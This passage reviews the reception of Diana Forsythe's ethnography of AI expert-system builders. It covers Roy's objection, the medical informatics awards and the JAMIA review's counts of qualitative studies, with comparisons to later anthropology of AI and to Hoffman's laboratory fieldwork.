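Edwards wrote in the endorsement printed with the paperback that Forsythe's essays broke ground in a new field, that they would stay useful to the growing number of social scientists studying computer cultures, and that her discussions of her own methods would serve as a model. All three reasons for recommending the book could hold even if Forsythe was wrong about the engineers, for example by overestimating how many of them held a belief.

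AcaWiki's contributor thought sociologists would find chapter 7, on the migraine system, the most intriguing. In it, Forsythe asks a traditional research question and answers it with evidence and theory before turning to what designers should do. Readers can also check her claims more easily in this chapter than in the others, because the system's builders published their own account of the design.

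### An objection from a computing course

In a 2004 paper, Roy accepted much of Forsythe's case. He agreed that turning a specialist's knowledge into rules loses some of it and distorts some of the rest, and he called the omissions she found systematic. But he objected to her choice of informants, who he wrote seemed "entirely ignorant of conceptions of knowledge held by the rest of their field". He argued that she had therefore mistaken the builders of rule-based systems for AI as a whole.

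His evidence is "What Is a Knowledge Representation?", an article from 1993 by Davis and colleagues. A knowledge representation is the form in which a program holds what it has been given to reason with, such as if-then rules. Davis and colleagues define it by five roles, which the invented migraine rule can illustrate:

- It is a stand-in for something in the world. The word "throbs" in the rule stands in for a pain.
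- It commits the builder to a view of what exists. The rule has a place for light and none for how the patient comes into the room.
- It embodies a theory of reasoning, including which conclusions the program may draw and which it should.
- It is a medium for efficient computation, so the builder has to choose a form that a computer can process quickly.
- It is a language in which people tell each other what they know. The neurologist has to understand the rule before she can correct it.

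A stand-in always leaves out part of what it stands for, and a builder who decides what exists for the program excludes everything else. Roy concluded that some AI researchers already understood that omissions were unavoidable, though they used different words from Forsythe's. Their article appeared in the same year as the journal version of her chapter 3.

The book's titles support Roy's point, since they name artificial intelligence although Forsythe did her fieldwork mainly among people building expert systems. The history in *Thinking science with thinking machines* (Hoffman, 2015) also supports him. Academic AI researchers never unanimously embraced expert systems, and several prominent ones thought they distracted the field from the serious study of intelligence. Industry money kept expert systems prominent for a while, which may be why an observer in the late 1980s could take them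 for the main work of AI.

The objection is weaker against what Forsythe found in the laboratories she studied. She compared what people said about knowledge with how they worked, and a theoretical article is evidence only of what they said. A researcher could write that every representation leaves things out and still interview only one neurologist. Roy offers no observations from other laboratories, which he would have needed to show that the rest of AI worked differently.

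He also blamed the rules themselves for the engineers' narrow idea of knowledge. He argued that human experts use many representations and learn from life as well as from professional training, and that a truly expert program would need both.

Case-based reasoning, which Hoffman describes as a kind of successor to expert systems, provides a partial test of this explanation. Its programs work from a general script of a task and adapt it by analogy with similar tasks, so builders no longer had to express everything as rules. But these programs were cheaper partly because researchers with only a superficial knowledge of a task could work out much of the script themselves, which meant builders could consult specialists even less than before. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rules were the main obstacle, though they may still have made things worse.

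Roy called himself less pessimistic than Forsythe about AI, yet he thought any system based on extracting and encoding an expert's knowledge was "doomed to failure". His paper is three pages of coursework with four references, two of them to Forsythe. It shows that a reader hopeful about AI could accept most of her criticism, but it adds no evidence about engineers.

### Honors in medical informatics

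People in medical informatics have been generous to Forsythe, although she criticized the field at length. At the 2013 meeting of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), Laurie Novak and four colleagues presented a panel named after the book, with a subtitle about Forsythe and the importance of interpretive research. Interpretive researchers try to work out what people's actions mean to them, whereas much research on medical software measures outcomes.

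According to Make4all's *AMIA trip report*, an attendee's blog post, perhaps only a few people had read Forsythe's work, but it had enormously influenced those who did. One panelist compared her to Arthur Kleinman, who helped distinguish disease as an abstraction from illness as a person experiences it. The comparison fits the gap between doctors and patients in the migraine project.

The same blogger heard a speaker discuss a study that pooled results on systems for entering doctors' orders. The blogger commented that its authors had concluded, without realizing it, that the systems would work better if designers applied the basics of contextual inquiry, a method of observing and questioning people as they work. Forsythe had made much the same complaint twenty years earlier, though the blogger's comment is only one listener's aside about someone else's study.

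AMIA gives a Diana Forsythe Award for the paper that best exemplifies "the spirit and scholarship" of her work between informatics and the social sciences, and the American Anthropological Association also has a prize in her name. Both prizes honor Forsythe rather than the book. AMIA's list of winners starts in 2001, the year the book came out, so its award is very unlikely to have resulted from the book's reception.

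The titles of the winning papers give some idea of what the field valued in her work. Joel Novek won in 2003 for a paper on why an automated drug distribution system "was sent back to the manufacturer", and Nelly Oudshoorn won in 2009 for one on the invisible work that patients and staff do when doctors monitor hearts from a distance. Judging by the titles, most winners studied people using technology in hospitals, clinics and homes, and very few seem to have studied the people who build it.

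The group of admirers may also be fairly small. Madhu Reddy won the award in 2002, shared it in 2010, and was one of the five people behind the 2013 panel.

### What a medical journal published

In 2021 the association's journal, JAMIA, published a special issue in Forsythe's honor. Unertl, Abraham and Bakken called the book "landmark" in their editorial. Harsh criticism would be unexpected in such an issue. The review by Hussain and colleagues in the same issue is more informative because they counted what the journal had published.

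They searched PubMed for JAMIA articles from 1994 to 2019 that used words such as "qualitative", "interview" or "ethnographic", and found 531 candidates. After reading them, the team excluded 373, including reviews, essays and studies with almost entirely numerical results. The remaining 158 were mainly qualitative, meaning that their conclusions were based more on what people said, did or wrote than on measurements. These were 4.2% of the 3,791 articles JAMIA published in that time.

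Hussain and colleagues then sorted the 158 by purpose:

| Purpose of the study | Articles |
|---|---|
| Describe how people use a technology | 43 |
| Understand users' needs before design | 41 |
| Evaluate a system before real use | 29 |
| Learn from introducing a system | 26 |
| Assess a system's impact | 8 |
| Analyze how developers build technology | 6 |
| Define terms, courses, policies or a research area | 5 |

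Six of the articles in the review, which covers twenty-six years, are about Forsythe's own subject. In the example it gives, researchers interviewed staff at companies that sell electronic health records about how they designed for users.

Later research matched her advice to designers more closely than her choice of subject. In the 41 studies of users' needs, researchers did roughly what she had said designers neglected, and such articles became more common after 2011. The book may have encouraged some of this work, but there were other reasons to do it. A US government program paid for wider use of electronic health records, and many institutions that bought them became research sites.

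Forsythe would have been less pleased with the articles' methods. The field honors her for looking beyond interviews, but 111 of the 158 articles used them. Sixty-four used observation, and some used both. Only two were ethnographic, and only one cited a method of analysis from STS. Both numbers surprised Hussain and colleagues, given Forsythe's background.

The search could have missed a few ethnographies because its terms included "ethnographic" but not "ethnography", though most such articles would also mention interviews or observations. The team excluded essays, so Forsythe's own 1998 commentary in JAMIA would not have counted. They also covered only one journal, and other health informatics journals had published more of this kind of work. AMIA's award list is consistent with that. Of the ten winning papers whose journal is listed, five appeared in the *International Journal of Medical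 Informatics* and none in JAMIA.

The count also doesn't show whether Forsythe's complaint about untrained ethnographers is justified, because Hussain and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. They found that 66 of the 158 studies cited no source for their method of analysis, which may be because the researchers were poorly trained or only because of word limits.

Hussain and colleagues use the book as a starting point and extend it to people Forsythe hardly studied. The builders she studied were mostly academics. Hussain and colleagues want researchers to study software companies, hospital managers, insurers and policy makers too, since these shape the systems that doctors and patients have to use. This could change the explanation for bad software as well as who is blamed for it, because even a designer who had spent a year on the ward would have to include the required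 fields. Their review cites John Halamka, who co-chaired a federal committee on health technology standards, for the view that policy makers put data collection first and so created repetitive data entry of little value.

### Later anthropology of AI

Edwards had expected social scientists studying computer cultures to find the book useful. One of them, Cearns (2026), cites Forsythe once in *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology. The citation, in the conclusion, supports the general point that AI raises questions about how technology and humanity "coexist and co-evolve". Cearns doesn't discuss what Forsythe found in the laboratories.

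Some of its arguments are still close to Forsythe's, though Cearns credits them to other scholars. One is that companies pay people low wages to label and sort the data that AI systems learn from, and that this work is often hidden. Forsythe had seen engineers omit meetings and upkeep when they described their own jobs. In data labeling, the omitted work is done by people the engineers may never meet, so the idea of deletion also applies to systems that learn from data and probably matters more there.

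Forsythe's criticism of the belief that knowledge applies everywhere also extends to programs trained on data. Cearns describes a debate about "data universalism", the assumption that data function the same way in every setting. If a company trains a program on thousands of records from the neurologist's referral clinic, where family doctors have already ruled out most sinus trouble, the program will link one-sided throbbing pain to migraine too strongly for patients at a walk-in clinic. The hand-written rule had the same fault, but a colleague could read it and object.

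The parts of Forsythe's account that depend on the interview carry over less easily. An expert system could contain only what a specialist managed to say and an engineer managed to write down. Given enough video of patients walking in, together with their diagnoses, a program that learns from examples might find the pattern the neurologist sees without her having to explain it. Reliance on one expert is also mainly a feature of expert systems, since a data set can combine the judgments of hundreds.

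Even so, a program can't learn from what nobody recorded. If the nurse's remark in the corridor never reaches the patient's file, a learning system will lack it just as the rules did. Forsythe's explanation of how tacit knowledge disappears between the interview and the program is about hand-written rules, but her broader question about what knowledge system builders consider worth collecting applies to both kinds of system.

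Cearns also describes a British local authority that used commercial software to combine public records about parents and produce a risk profile for each child. People disagreed about how far it should inform social workers' decisions and whether it should replace them. Chapter 1's criticism of designers who relied on formal knowledge alone involves a similar question.

### A second observer

Hoffman's fieldwork is a useful comparison because Forsythe's findings came from one observer with unusually close ties to computing. Hoffman, a sociologist, entered two other AI laboratories with what he called "relative technical incompetence", which he found let him ask simple questions that an experienced practitioner might have been embarrassed to ask. From 2004 to 2007 he attended more than 200 meetings and demonstrations in one computer science department in the American Midwest, and he interviewed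 every member of both laboratories. He was studying how they separated basic from applied science, not testing Forsythe's claims, but two of the episodes he recorded bear on those claims.

In one case, a laboratory built a program that answered questions from a mechanical aptitude test for engineers by analogy with problems it had already been given. Someone had to enter each question as a drawing, and the program got 70% right only when that person was a laboratory member who knew the entry system well. Hoffman suspected that success depended heavily on how well working with the system had trained its human operators, and noted that nobody at the laboratory discussed this. Forsythe would have called this a deletion, because the laboratory left the skilled work of entering the drawings out of its account of what the program could do.

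The other episode concerned software for teaching middle-school students to express cause and effect in a formal language. When the project ran into trouble, the head of the laboratory blamed the programming language used for the interface and the schools where the team had tried the software. He said the problems "had nothing to do with the intellectual interests of our lab". The designers Forsythe studied had blamed users in much the same way.

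But when the project's designer presented it, a staff researcher at the same laboratory asked whom the software was for and whether the students could write the sentences correctly after they stopped using it. The designer agreed that the criticisms were fair. These builders did sometimes examine their assumptions, which readers of Forsythe's account would not expect.

They also disagreed about what they were doing. The staff researcher thought "real AI" meant discovering new techniques, and dismissed the expert systems he had once built for industry as "AI-lite". The head of the other laboratory, who built AI systems himself, thought AI became "hallucinatory" once researchers removed it from the places where people would use it. His view was close to Forsythe's own complaint.
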